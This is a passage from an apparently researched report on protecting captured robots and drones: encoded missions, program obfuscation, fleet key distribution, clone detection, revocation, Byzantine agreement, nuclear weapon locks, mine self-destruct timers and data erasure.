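Castelló Ferrer and colleagues tried this with up to 16 robots and missions of two to eight steps, in simulation and with real robots. Every mission finished within the time limit of 5,100 seconds, the longest the batteries could last. Larger groups finished sooner. In a second mission, 16 robots had to form the walls of a maze by stopping in particular squares, and groups of 16 to 28 succeeded. The largest group exchanged about 70 kilobytes in total.

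Castelló Ferrer and colleagues also calculated how much storage and computing time longer missions would need, using Lego sets as examples. A tree for the 7,541 pieces of the Millennium Falcon takes up 235 kilobytes. The robots' small computer generated it in 0.35 seconds and checked a proof in about 0.002 seconds. The robots did not build the model, but storage and computing time would not be serious obstacles.

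Secrecy is a bigger problem, and none of these experiments included a captor. Castelló Ferrer and colleagues argue that capturing one robot is inefficient because it may hold too little readable information to reveal the mission. But the first mission had only eight possible colours and one possible action, so a captor could hash all eight combinations, compare them with the leaves and read off the whole sequence. For the maze, 25 hashes would reveal every wall, but the robots couldn't work out the layout because nobody had programmed them to try this.

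Longer missions don't fix this by themselves. The secrecy depends on how hard a single step is to guess, because the captor can test each guess against every leaf at once. If each piece of the Lego model could go in a million places, a million hashes for each type of piece would be enough to search the whole plan.

A captor who had guessed the steps could also use the captured robot to send valid proofs for work that nobody had done. Castelló Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that a proof doesn't guarantee the robot carried out the action. They suggest adding the location to each leaf or having other robots check the work. In the small arena, adding the location as one of 25 squares would raise the number of guesses from eight to 200.

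The operator must also know every step and its order before the mission starts, which is a poor fit for a robot that has to handle unexpected events. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020) extends the idea to the software processes inside a single robot. A captor could guess those instructions too if there were few possible inputs.

### Hiding a program from whoever runs it

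Hashing can't hide the program that flies the robot, because the processor has to run it. The remaining option is to obfuscate the program, which means rewriting it so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how. Commercial tools do this well enough to slow an analyst down, but cryptographers wanted a guarantee that the program would stay unintelligible.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proved that no obfuscation method can turn every program into a "virtual black box", the strongest guarantee the paper considers. Someone who had the code of such a program could learn nothing more from it than they could by feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs.

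A simplified version of the argument uses two programs. The first contains a long random password and a long random answer. It returns the answer if someone enters the password and zero for any other input. The second program takes another program as input, tries the password on it and returns 1 if it gets the right answer.

Somebody who can only feed inputs to these programs will never guess the password, so to them the first looks exactly like a program that always returns zero. But anybody who has the first program's code can give it to the second program, which then returns 1. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because scrambling doesn't change what the code does. Somebody with the code can therefore learn something that they couldn't learn from the outputs alone. Barak and colleagues combined the two parts into a single program. They also constructed programs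 whose original source code anybody can recover from any working version, and signature schemes that are secure in normal use but whose private key anybody can extract from a program that signs with it.

Barak and colleagues admit that these examples are somewhat contrived. Flight software doesn't normally accept other programs as input and test them for a secret password. The proof rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't show that a captor can understand any particular robot's software.

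Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation, has been much more successful. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can tell in any practical amount of time which of them was obfuscated. Cryptographers published the first plausible construction in 2013, and in 2020 three cryptographers published one based on mathematical assumptions that researchers had already studied for years.

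This guarantee can hide a key inside a carefully designed program, but it doesn't necessarily hide everything an operator might want to keep secret. Suppose a drone's target-ranking formula could be written in two ways that always choose the same target. Obfuscation would hide which version the drone carries, but a captor could still run the program and see what it chose.

A designer can't use either result to estimate how long a real robot's software would stay secret. The impossibility proof uses programs unlike a robot's, and the known constructions for the weaker guarantee are far too slow to run a drone's vision model. Even if the software were a perfect black box, a captor could repurpose the robot by using the software without understanding it.

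### What has to stay readable

Suppose a robot is inspecting ten sites along a pipeline, without any contact with its operator, and someone captures it at the fourth. If it encrypted each site's records with the operator's public key before moving on, the captor can't read the measurements from the first three. The captor may still get the fourth site's data, along with any map or other results the robot has kept for later use.

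The instructions for the fifth site are harder to hide. The robot has to know roughly where that site is to plan its route and save enough battery power to get there, so its designer can't use the location as the secret that unlocks the instructions. The operator could instead leave a tag at each site carrying a random 128-bit number, which the robot would read on arrival and use as the key. Nobody could guess that number, so the captor would have to go to the fifth site and find the tag. If the operator learned of the capture before then, someone could remove the tag.

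Tags only work if somebody can visit the sites beforehand, which is possible on a pipeline but not on an unexplored planet or behind enemy lines. In those places the robot has to unlock its instructions using what it finds, and their secrecy depends on how hard that is for the captor to predict. It may not be very hard if the captor knows the area better than the operator does.

The robot's vision model, control software and lost-link procedure are the hardest secrets to protect. The robot needs them at every site, so keeping them secret depends on the hardware. The designer can at least leave out abilities the robot won't use. A pipeline robot that looks for corroded valves doesn't need a general-purpose model that also recognises vehicles and people.

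The robot also has to keep the key that identifies it to other robots. If the whole fleet shares that key, the captor can use it to try to access every other robot.

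## Keeping one captured unit from compromising the fleet

A captor who extracts a drone's keys can impersonate it, decrypt messages recorded before the capture if the same keys protected them, or join the fleet and collect the maps and target lists that its members share. *A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) describes a cruder attack, in which the captor keeps sending messages to the units that trust the captured one until their batteries run down.

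A captor who deceives a drone's sensors doesn't even need the keys, because the drone signs the false report itself.

How far the damage spreads depends on how the operator distributed the keys. Much of the theory comes from work on sensor networks, which consist of hundreds or thousands of cheap battery-powered instruments that send radio messages to their neighbours. An aircraft might scatter them over a battlefield, so designers assumed from the start that an enemy would pick some up.

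### Three ways to distribute keys

The simplest method gives every unit the same key. The key takes 16 bytes of storage, and a new unit can join immediately. But a single capture exposes every link in the fleet, and the operator can't shut out the captured unit without shutting out the rest. Sending out a new key encrypted with the old one doesn't help, since the captor can decrypt that message too.

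At the other extreme, each pair of units has its own key. In a fleet of *n* units, each unit stores *n* − 1 keys and the operator generates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. A captor learns the keys for the captured unit's own links and nothing about the links between other units. Storage is easy for a fleet of 100 drones, since each drone's 99 keys take up about 1.6 kilobytes. Eschenauer and Gligor were planning for 10,000 sensors, where even short keys would have taken 80 kilobytes per sensor, mostly for partners too far away to reach by radio. A modern drone computer has plenty of room for that, but adding a unit later is still awkward because every existing unit needs a new key.

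Eschenauer and Gligor proposed a compromise in which the operator generates a large pool of *P* keys and loads each unit with *m* of them, chosen at random. Two neighbours compare the identification numbers of their keys and use a key they share. If they share none, units between them relay a new key. With 250 keys per unit from a pool of 100,000, about half of all pairs share a key, which is enough to connect a network of 10,000 sensors if each has around 40 others in radio range.

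The cost is that other units hold some of the same keys as the captured one. The chance that a particular key is missing from one captured unit is 1 − *m*/*P*, so the chance that it is missing from all of *x* captured units is that number multiplied by itself *x* times. A captor therefore holds the key to this fraction of the links between other units:

exposed fraction = 1 − (1 − *m*/*P*)^*x*

With *m* = 250 and *P* = 100,000, one capture exposes 0.25 per cent of the other links, 50 captures expose about 12 per cent, and 100 expose about 22 per cent.

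| Scheme, for 10,000 units | Keys in each unit | Other links exposed after 1 capture | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A key for each pair | 9,999 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random sets from a pool of 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 12% | 22% |

The captor still has to pick up the radio signals on an exposed link to read it. But the formula doesn't include the size of the fleet, so the captor can expose the same share of links in a larger fleet by capturing a smaller share of its units. In a fleet of 10,000, capturing 50 units, or 0.5 per cent, exposes 12 per cent of the remaining links.

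### Requiring more than one key in common

Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, changed the rule so that two units can connect only if they share at least *q* keys. The units hash all their shared keys to make the key for their link, so a captor needs all of them to calculate the link key.

If each unit holds 200 keys and any two units have a one-in-three chance of being able to connect, 50 captures expose 9.52 per cent of the other links under the original scheme. Requiring two shared keys cuts this to 4.74 per cent. But two units are less likely to share two keys than one, so the operator has to draw the keys from a smaller pool to keep the same chance of connecting, and each captured unit then exposes a larger share of that pool. By Chan and colleagues' formula, the advantage disappears at around 125 captures. After 200, requiring two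 shared keys exposes about 42 per cent of the other links, compared with 33 per cent under the original scheme.

Chan and colleagues consider this a good trade because small attacks are cheaper and harder to notice. An operator can mistake one silent sensor for a radio fault, but not 200. That argument is weaker for drones in a long war, where an enemy can collect a few wrecks a week without mounting a large attack. Unless the operator changes the keys regularly, the enemy will accumulate usable keys from these wrecks.

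They also describe a way to strengthen a link after two units have connected. One unit sends the other several random numbers, each through a different neighbour, and both units combine all the numbers with the original key to make a new one. To work out the new key, a captor needs the original key and must be able to read at least one hop on every route. If the captor can read a tenth of all links, using three neighbours reduces the chance of reading the strengthened link from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,458. The radio traffic needed to set up the network increases roughly tenfold.

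### Fleets that can afford public keys

Eschenauer and Gligor used pre-loaded keys because public-key cryptography was too demanding for their sensors. On a mid-range processor of the time, one digital signature took about 8,000 times as much energy as encrypting the same amount of data with an ordinary secret key.

The objection that public-key cryptography is too demanding for small drones is now much weaker. In *Dronecrypt*, Ozmen and Yavuz (2019) ran public-key encryption and signatures on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone. By doing some of the calculations in advance, they cut energy use by a factor of up to 35 compared with standard public-key methods. The drone had to store a 64-kilobyte private key, which fits in its one megabyte of flash memory.

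In a public-key system, the operator gives each unit a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that unit. Two units that meet check each other's certificates, agree on a fresh key for the conversation and erase it afterwards. The protocol by Yadav and colleagues, for example, lets two drones set up a fresh key without continuous help from the ground station. A captor who opens one drone gets no keys to the links between the others, and storage hardly grows with the size of the fleet.

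So a new fleet of drones has little reason to use random key sets, though they may still suit very cheap sensors. Public keys don't stop a captured unit from using its own identity, however, because its certificate remains valid until the operator cancels it.

### Copies of a captured unit

A captor can load one unit's keys into any number of similar machines. Parno, Perrig and Gligor point out in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks* (2005) that these clones can send false data from many places at once, dividing it among themselves so that no single clone looks suspicious enough to remove. A physical unclonable function makes copying harder only if the other units require a fresh response from the original chip.

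Clones can be detected because they share an identity but are in different places at the same time. In the simplest method, every unit reports the identities and stated locations of its neighbours to a base station, which checks for conflicting locations for the same identity. This catches every clone if all the messages arrive, but an enemy can defeat it by jamming or capturing the base station.

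Parno and colleagues have the units do the checking themselves. Each unit signs a statement of its location and broadcasts it. Its neighbours check that the claim is plausible, since they can hear the unit and know roughly how far its radio reaches, and some of them forward it to randomly chosen units called witnesses. If the same identity appears at *L* locations in a network of *n* units, and each claim reaches *w* witnesses, the chance that some witness receives two conflicting claims is at least

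1 − exp(−*w*² × *L*(*L* − 1) / 2*n*)

In a network of 10,000 units, 100 witnesses per claim detect a single clone 63 per cent of the time. With two clones, the identity appears in three places and the chance rises to 95 per cent. The method works with so few witnesses because the number of possible matches grows much faster than the number of witnesses, which is also why two people in a small group often share a birthday.

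The witness then sends both signed claims to the whole network. Any unit can check the signatures and stop trusting that identity, without having to trust the witness. This is a big advantage over a system in which units accuse each other without proof.

The stored claims would have filled about 91 per cent of the working memory of a typical sensor of the time. In a version that needs less memory, every unit that relays a claim keeps a copy, which leaves a trail of copies across the network. If trails from two locations cross, the unit at the crossing holds both claims. In simulations, five trails from each location gave a 95 per cent chance of a crossing.

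These methods assume that units stay almost still during a check. For moving units, each claim has to include the time as well as the place, as Mishra (2017) describes. Most schemes for mobile networks also rely on a base station. Suppose a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second claims to be at two places 3 kilometres apart within a minute. It would have had to fly at 50 metres per second or more, so at least one of the claims must come from a clone or contain a wrong position. An enemy could exploit this by spoofing an uncompromised drone's satellite navigation so that it signs an impossible claim and is expelled.

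A captor can also avoid the test by keeping the original in a workshop and sending out only one copy, so that only one location is reported. In Parno and colleagues' scheme, units stop communicating with a neighbour that misses a round of checks until it completes a new one. Because these checks detect duplication, they can miss a capture.

### Cancelling a unit's credentials

Revocation means telling the rest of the fleet to stop accepting a unit's credentials. With certificates, the operator broadcasts a signed list of cancelled units. With random key sets, as in Eschenauer and Gligor's scheme, a controller broadcasts a signed list of the captured unit's keys, and every other unit deletes them. This also breaks any links between uncaptured units that were using those keys. After 50 revocations, an uncaptured unit has lost an average of 29 of its 250 keys and has to set up some of its links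 again.

Revocation can't recover anything the fleet has already sent to the captor, and it only reaches units that have a working link. If a drone is two hours into a six-hour flight under jamming when the operator learns of a capture, it will keep trusting the captured unit for the remaining four hours, which gives the captor a reason to keep jamming.

One remedy is to let units pass the list to each other. The operator signs the list, so a captured unit can't alter it, though it can fail to pass it on. Each list needs a number or date so that units can keep the newest one. Otherwise, a captor could replay a list from before the capture. A drone that has contact only with the captor still won't receive the new list.

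The operator can also issue short-lived certificates. If they last 12 hours, a captured unit can pass as trusted to an isolated drone for at most 12 hours, provided the operator refuses to renew its certificate. But the other units will also reject a legitimate unit that has been out of contact for 13 hours. The certificates therefore have to outlast the longest loss of contact the operator expects, which in deep water or behind enemy lines may be most of the mission. An allow-list, like the one for Starlink terminals in Ukraine, also shuts out every unit the operator hasn't approved, including legitimate ones.

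Neighbouring units can cut off a captured one faster than a distant operator can. In Chan and colleagues' design, a unit loses its connections once a set number of others have voted against it. They suggest a threshold of at most five votes for networks of 1,000 to 10,000 units. Each voter reveals a secret number, which the others check against a Merkle tree, the same structure of hashes that stored missions in the swarm experiments.

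A captor with a few units could use those votes to expel honest ones. Chan and colleagues limit this by locking each vote until the voter has made direct contact with its target. They acknowledge that a captured unit could also avoid expulsion, which takes five votes, by misbehaving in front of only four neighbours. They recommend voting as a quick first response that still needs to be backed up by the operator's revocations.

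### When a trusted unit lies

All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the capture. Until then, the captured unit has valid credentials and can report whatever its captor likes. Computer scientists call a member that sends wrong information "Byzantine", whether the cause is capture or a fault.

In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signatures, the honest members of a group can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of it. A group therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars, so four drones can tolerate one liar and 12 can tolerate three.

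Without signed messages, one liar among three drones can prevent agreement. Suppose A tells B to attack, and C tells B that A's order was to retreat. B can't tell whether A gave them different orders or C is lying, because it receives the same messages either way. Signatures solve this problem because C can't forge an order from A, and if A signs two different orders, B and C can compare them and prove that A cheated. With signatures, the drones can agree despite any number of liars, as long as messages arrive within a known time. If an enemy can delay messages for an unknown period, as a jammer can, more than two-thirds of the drones must be honest even when messages are signed.

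But drones can all agree on a false report. If 12 drones measure the same thing and three send false numbers, a signature proves who sent each number but not whether it is right. The drones could take the median of the 12 numbers, which stays within the range of the honest measurements as long as fewer than half of the numbers are false. This works only if several drones observe the same thing, so it wouldn't help with a survey robot working alone at the bottom of a lake.

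### Experiments with false reporters

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested this problem with small wheeled robots. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated how much of it was white, which was 25 per cent. They recorded their estimates on a blockchain, a shared log in which each new block contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Every robot kept a copy and ran the same rules on it.

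In an earlier scheme by Strobel and colleagues, a robot deposits tokens to submit an estimate and gets a reward if the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the group's average. Robots that keep sending outliers run out of tokens and can no longer report. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which also requires deposits, in reputation tokens, tested its method in simulation and on real robots with cameras.

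Zakir and colleagues tested Strobel's scheme on a simulated swarm of eight robots that others could join. The scheme coped with robots that falsely reported zero every time and joined one at a time. It failed when half of the original robots sent false reports, because these pulled the average down so far that the rules rejected honest newcomers as outliers. It also failed against robots that reported 9 points below the current average. The rules accepted each of these reports, which lowered the average and allowed the next report to be lower still.

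In their own system, the robots vote about every eight minutes. Each robot lists the members it suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. A newcomer can't vote until it has contributed a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten. The researchers began with 12 simulated robots and repeated each test ten times.

In one test, all 12 robots were honest at first. Liars then joined in pairs, with two more arriving for every robot removed. When newcomers could vote after a single estimate, the liars voted out the honest robots and grew to as much as 100 per cent of the swarm. When newcomers had to make ten estimates before voting, liars still reached 80 per cent, but most of them couldn't vote yet, and the honest robots brought their share back below 33 per cent by the end. The researchers stopped adding liars for the last 15 minutes of each run,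 which gave the swarm time to recover. A demonstration with eight real robots, run once for each of four settings, roughly matched the simulations.

A waiting period protects against newcomers, but a captured robot may have gained its vote long before it was captured. In the test closest to this case, some of the original 12 robots were liars from the start. The swarm removed more honest robots by mistake when the liars were subtle than when they were crude, and liars still made up about a third of the swarm. The swarm's estimate stayed within 5 percentage points of the true value, a margin equal to a fifth of that value.

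Zakir and colleagues also argue that lying robots can't exploit the voting as they exploited Strobel's published threshold, because each robot decides privately which others to suspect. That holds if the liar only watches the blockchain. But a captor who has opened one robot can read the rule it uses to choose suspects. If the whole swarm runs the same software, the captor can then work out how far a report can be from the truth before the other robots suspect its sender.

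## Locks, timers and self-destruction

A fleet can cut off a captured drone only after it detects the capture and the warning reaches the other drones. A mechanism inside the captured machine can work without any warning or communications link. The most elaborate of these mechanisms are the locks on American nuclear weapons, which engineers developed largely because the weapons were kept on allied soil, where somebody might seize them. Mines use a much simpler mechanism, a timer, and treaties limit how long a mine may stay dangerous.

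### Nuclear weapons on allied runways

Around 1960, American inspectors visited bases in Germany and Turkey where allied aircraft with German or Turkish pilots stood ready to take off carrying American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base told the inspectors he would shoot a pilot who tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

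A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), President Kennedy ordered PALs for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had sent, or would send, to NATO commands. According to the National Security Archive, he had stopped sending weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way.

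Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo listing four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest. It might stop one mentally ill person from setting off a weapon, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, or prevent American and allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis. The hardest task was to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force. Wiesner wrote that no lock could fully do this until engineers developed a way for the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

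*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) argues that capture was the main threat that permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, were meant to address. American commanders wanted small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where a Soviet invasion might overrun them on the first day. They had resisted PALs because they feared the locks would fail in a war and resented the suggestion that their troops couldn't be trusted. They accepted the locks when they saw that locked weapons could safely be kept closer to the front.

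### From combination locks to weapons that ruin themselves

Some of the first locks were ordinary mechanical combination locks. Depending on the weapon, they blocked the space where firing parts had to go, blocked an electrical circuit or kept people from reaching the arming mechanism. For certain bombs, Wiesner proposed a lock over the arming-plug socket, with the plugs kept in safes that could destroy their contents. Other weapons got an electromechanical switch that opened when it received a preset number.

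A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a captor who entered one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours. Designers responded with longer codes and with switches that stop accepting codes after too many wrong attempts. *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 1997) lists both.

| PAL category | Code | Limit on wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
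| Mechanical lock | Dialled combination | None listed |
| A | 4 digits | None listed |
| B | 4 digits, which the crew can enter from the cockpit | Later versions only |
| C | 6 digits | Yes |
| D | 6 digits, with several valid codes | Yes |
| F | 12 digits, with several valid codes | Yes |

The real limits on guesses are secret, but if a six-digit lock with one valid code allowed ten tries, a captor would have a one in 100,000 chance of opening it. The limit matters more than the length of the code. A short code is safe only if the captor can't copy the lock's contents and test guesses on the copy, where the limit wouldn't apply. With a copy, a computer testing five million codes a second could try every twelve-digit code in under three days.

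The early electrical locks had this weakness because engineers had attached them to the weapon's existing circuits, where a technician could wire around them. A design from January 1961 put the coded switch in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, with a cable running to a connector on the outside, so a captor would have to take the bomb apart and reassemble it to bypass the switch. Some switches also had misleading markings to confuse anyone without the manual. That same year, an engineer at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for the weapons' safety devices, pointed out that the manuals described the circuits in extreme detail and looked into how many copies would be printed.

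In 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory began working on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with it, since a captor might reach the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the approach was used in PAL categories D and F. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory. Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) cites a designer who considered bypassing a PAL extremely difficult.

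The US government's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) describes two ways to disable a nuclear weapon. A command disablement system lets a person on the spot damage the weapon non-violently. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and breaks them automatically. Neither system is fitted to every weapon. Command disablement helps only if the guards have time to act before they lose the weapon.

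Nobody outside the weapons programme can check how well these designs work. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who studied nuclear command, wrote in 1987 that even a captor with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was thought to be unable to set off one of the newer weapons without the code. An American admiral made a weaker claim to Congress in 1976, that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation, but the stockpile then had more of the older locks. Both statements concern detonation, and a captor who failed to set off the bomb would still have its plutonium and could study its design.

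Installing the locks also took far longer than planned. Wiesner expected every weapon in Europe to have one by August 1964. Bellovin found that in 1974 some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL, and that in 1981 half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

### What outsiders know and what they guess

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks on nuclear weapons. Bellovin, who has never had a security clearance, says he still knows nothing definite about how they work, but public documents establish some of what they do. The newest PAL has a microprocessor, and a PAL can accept different codes for different groups of weapons, for tests and for changing the codes. Bellovin reports that entering too many wrong codes permanently disables the weapon, while Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout that can be reset in one category of PAL.

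Bellovin says the rest is speculation. He thinks the code probably controls switches in the weapon's high-voltage circuit, and that the first models probably used rotors like those in wartime cipher machines. He also hypothesizes that the weapon stores its firing sequence encrypted and the code is the key, but he found no published evidence for this. He later obtained the 1961 design, which did interrupt a circuit, but at an earlier point than he had guessed.

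Bellovin also looked into a claim by Jim Frazer, a retired US National Security Agency cryptographer, that Kennedy's order led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Bellovin found no sign that any PAL in service uses it, and the codes are too short for any known public-key method. He speculates that the agency might instead have invented digital signatures, to prove who had sent an arming code.

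The encrypted design would be harder to defeat than a switch, which a captor can bridge with a piece of wire, because the weapon doesn't contain all the information it needs to work. This suits a bomb, which can sit idle for years until someone sends the code. A survey robot that has to work for weeks without contact can't wait for a code, but its designer could still lock a single function that the robot needs only when an operator is in contact, such as releasing a weapon or accepting new software.

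### Strong links, weak links and a real flight

A code lock doesn't protect a bomb from a fire or a plane crash. American weapons have separate safety devices for accidents, and Sandia had different groups of engineers design the locks and the safety devices.

The safety devices work by keeping electricity away from the detonators. A barrier surrounds the parts that could set off a nuclear explosion, and electricity can pass through it only by way of a tough mechanical switch called a strong link. The switch lets current through after it receives a particular sequence of signals, often 24 steps long. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, explain that most strong links allow only one attempt, because a single wrong step jams the mechanism. If each step is one of two possible signals, a random sequence has about one chance in 17 million of being right.

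Enough heat will destroy any barrier, so designers add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early in an accident. The *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* gives an example in which a capacitor fails at 450°F (232°C), while the strong link holds until 1,100°F (593°C). In a fuel fire, the capacitor melts first, disabling the weapon while the strong link still blocks the current. The two parts should sit close together so that they heat up at the same rate. Plummer and Greenwood admit that the parts were not always close together in the first generation, and that a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link before the capacitor failed.

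Engineers in the 1950s relied on ordinary parts to fail safely, assuming, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. But charred insulation and loose wires can create new circuits, and Plummer and Greenwood write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A robot designer who assumes that a crash will destroy the memory chip makes the same kind of mistake. The Russian drones that failed to explode at Zaporizhzhia still had readable files.

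Nuclear weapons usually have two strong links. One opens when a person enters a signal, which the weapon must not store. The other opens after sensors detect the accelerations of a real flight. Each has less than one chance in 1,000 of failing in an accident. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million, the limit for American weapons.

But accidents can resemble a deliberate attack. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, as it would have in a deliberate drop.

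Flight sensors make a stolen warhead harder to use, because a captor without the missile has to imitate its flight. But the sensors can't be used to identify who launched the missile. Bellovin points out that their signals come from outside the tamper-resistant barrier, so a captor could presumably fake them. The sequence that opens the strong link isn't secret, because it only has to be one that an accident won't produce.

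Crews may also switch off a safety device that gets in the way. One type of American bomb in NATO service was carried by ageing F-4 aircraft, which couldn't send the signal for the strong link, one of the bomb's two safety devices, in flight. A Sandia engineer wanted the loading crew to enter the signal on the ground, as late as they could. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so the bombs stood on alert with the strong link out of action.

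### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had made a similar choice with its intercontinental missiles. He said that from 1962 to 1977 the code for unlocking them was 00000000, because commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (Nextgov, January 2014) repeated a Foreign Policy report that the military had denied this to Congress, stating that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

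Blair (2015) answered by quoting the Air Force's own documents. A manual that took effect in June 1973 gave 00000000 as the normal setting for the eight code switches on the launch panel. The launch checklist had the crew turn a switch to "enable" but not enter a code. By March 1978, a new manual had added a step for entering an unlock code. The Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes a programme to remove the enable code from the launch centres and have headquarters send it with the launch order, so that one of the two crew members could sleep on duty.

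These documents strongly support Blair's main point, that before 1977 a crew needed nothing from outside to unlock its missiles. The Air Force's wording could still be accurate, because the 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that the panel released when the crew turned the switch. The zeros may therefore have been a neutral setting that let a stored code through, rather than the code itself. In either case, anyone who captured the launch centre would have had the code.

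Bellovin adds that the panel controlled the missile and was not a PAL, which is inside the warhead and stays with it if someone removes the warhead from the missile. The story is therefore poor evidence about the locks in Europe, but it does show how an operator can weaken a lock by storing the code next to it. A drone's owner does the same by leaving the encryption key in a file on the same memory card as the encrypted data.

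### Timers set by treaty

The first widely adopted rule about machines that keep working after their owners lose control of them concerned sea mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes had to become harmless when they missed their targets. Countries whose mines didn't yet meet these requirements only had to convert their stocks as soon as they could.

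The modern equivalent for land mines is *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, an agreement under the UN convention on conventional weapons. It covers three mechanisms: self-destruction, which destroys the mine automatically; self-neutralisation, which makes it inoperable; and self-deactivation, which disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out for good.

The protocol's Technical Annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivating back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If *b* is the share of back-ups that fail, and these failures are independent of failures to self-destruct, then

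0.10 × *b* ≤ 0.001, so *b* ≤ 0.01

The back-up may therefore fail in at most one case in 100. Out of 100,000 activated mines, up to 10,000 may remain after a month and 100 may still work after four months. (The back-up could be slightly worse if some mines destroy themselves late, between day 30 and day 120.)

The result depends heavily on the two mechanisms failing independently. If every mine with a bad back-up also failed to self-destruct, perhaps because of a shared manufacturing fault, 1,000 mines would still work after 120 days. That is ten times the limit, even though each mechanism would have passed a separate test. Some faults are less dangerous, such as a battery that dies early, which stops the mine from destroying itself but also leaves it unable to fire.

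The limits have several gaps. They count only activated mines, and they govern how mines are designed and built, not what people find in the ground years later. A mine that no longer works still contains explosive. Soldiers may lay by hand mines without timers inside fenced, marked and guarded areas, and scattered anti-vehicle mines need timers only "to the extent feasible". Governments could also delay applying the limits to older stocks for up to nine years. Most countries have since joined a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines.

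A timer suits a lost robot because it needs neither a communications link nor a way to detect capture. A software permit that expires works the same way. But a timer does nothing until it runs out, and the captor has the machine in the meantime. The captor's workshop could also disconnect the timer or replace the battery. Timers are therefore much better at protecting farmers from forgotten mines than at keeping secrets from an enemy.

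### What people found in the ground

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon's claimed reliability implied that only about a dozen would fail to destroy themselves. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a clearance company had found nearly 2,000 of them in one sector of Kuwait. That is about 1.7 per cent of all the mines used, well below the 10 per cent that the treaty later allowed but more than 100 times what the Pentagon's figure implied. The true share was probably higher, because there were other sectors. Some of the mines' batteries had presumably run out, so the count doesn't show how many could still have exploded.

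There is similar evidence for the M85, a small bomblet that Israel fired in large numbers into Lebanon in 2006. It has a back-up fuse that should destroy it if it doesn't explode on impact. Tests had put its failure rate at around 1 per cent or less. Researchers working with Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines, examined individual strike sites and estimated that about 10 per cent had failed.

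Although the two weapons work differently and searchers can't count every dud in either place, both cases suggest that self-destruct mechanisms fail more often on a battlefield than on a test range, where engineers choose the ground and the weapons are in good condition. A designer who uses one to protect a robot's secrets should plan for failures and encrypt the data as well.

### Erasing, breaking, burning and exploding

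Designers have four main ways to make a captured robot useless. The fastest ones differ greatly in how much harm they do.

| Method | Time | Can the owner reverse it? | Danger to a finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the keys | Less than a second | Yes, with a copy of the keys | None |
| Breaking a part | Milliseconds to seconds | Only by replacing the part | Usually slight |
| Burning the electronics | Seconds to minutes | No | Burns, toxic smoke, a spreading fire |
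| Exploding | Milliseconds | No | Injury or death, even later if the charge failed |

Zeroization, the erasure of encryption keys, is the best first choice for a machine that has encrypted its data properly. But it leaves the motors and sensors intact, and a laboratory can keep the encrypted chip in case somebody breaks the encryption later. Physical destruction can prevent reuse of the hardware or later decryption if it targets the right part. If a self-destruct mechanism destroys only the motor controller, a workshop can replace the controller, and the memory remains intact.

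Burning the electronics also destroys the memory chips, but only if the heat reaches them. The fire can spread to dry grass, a ship's deck or the robot's own lithium battery.

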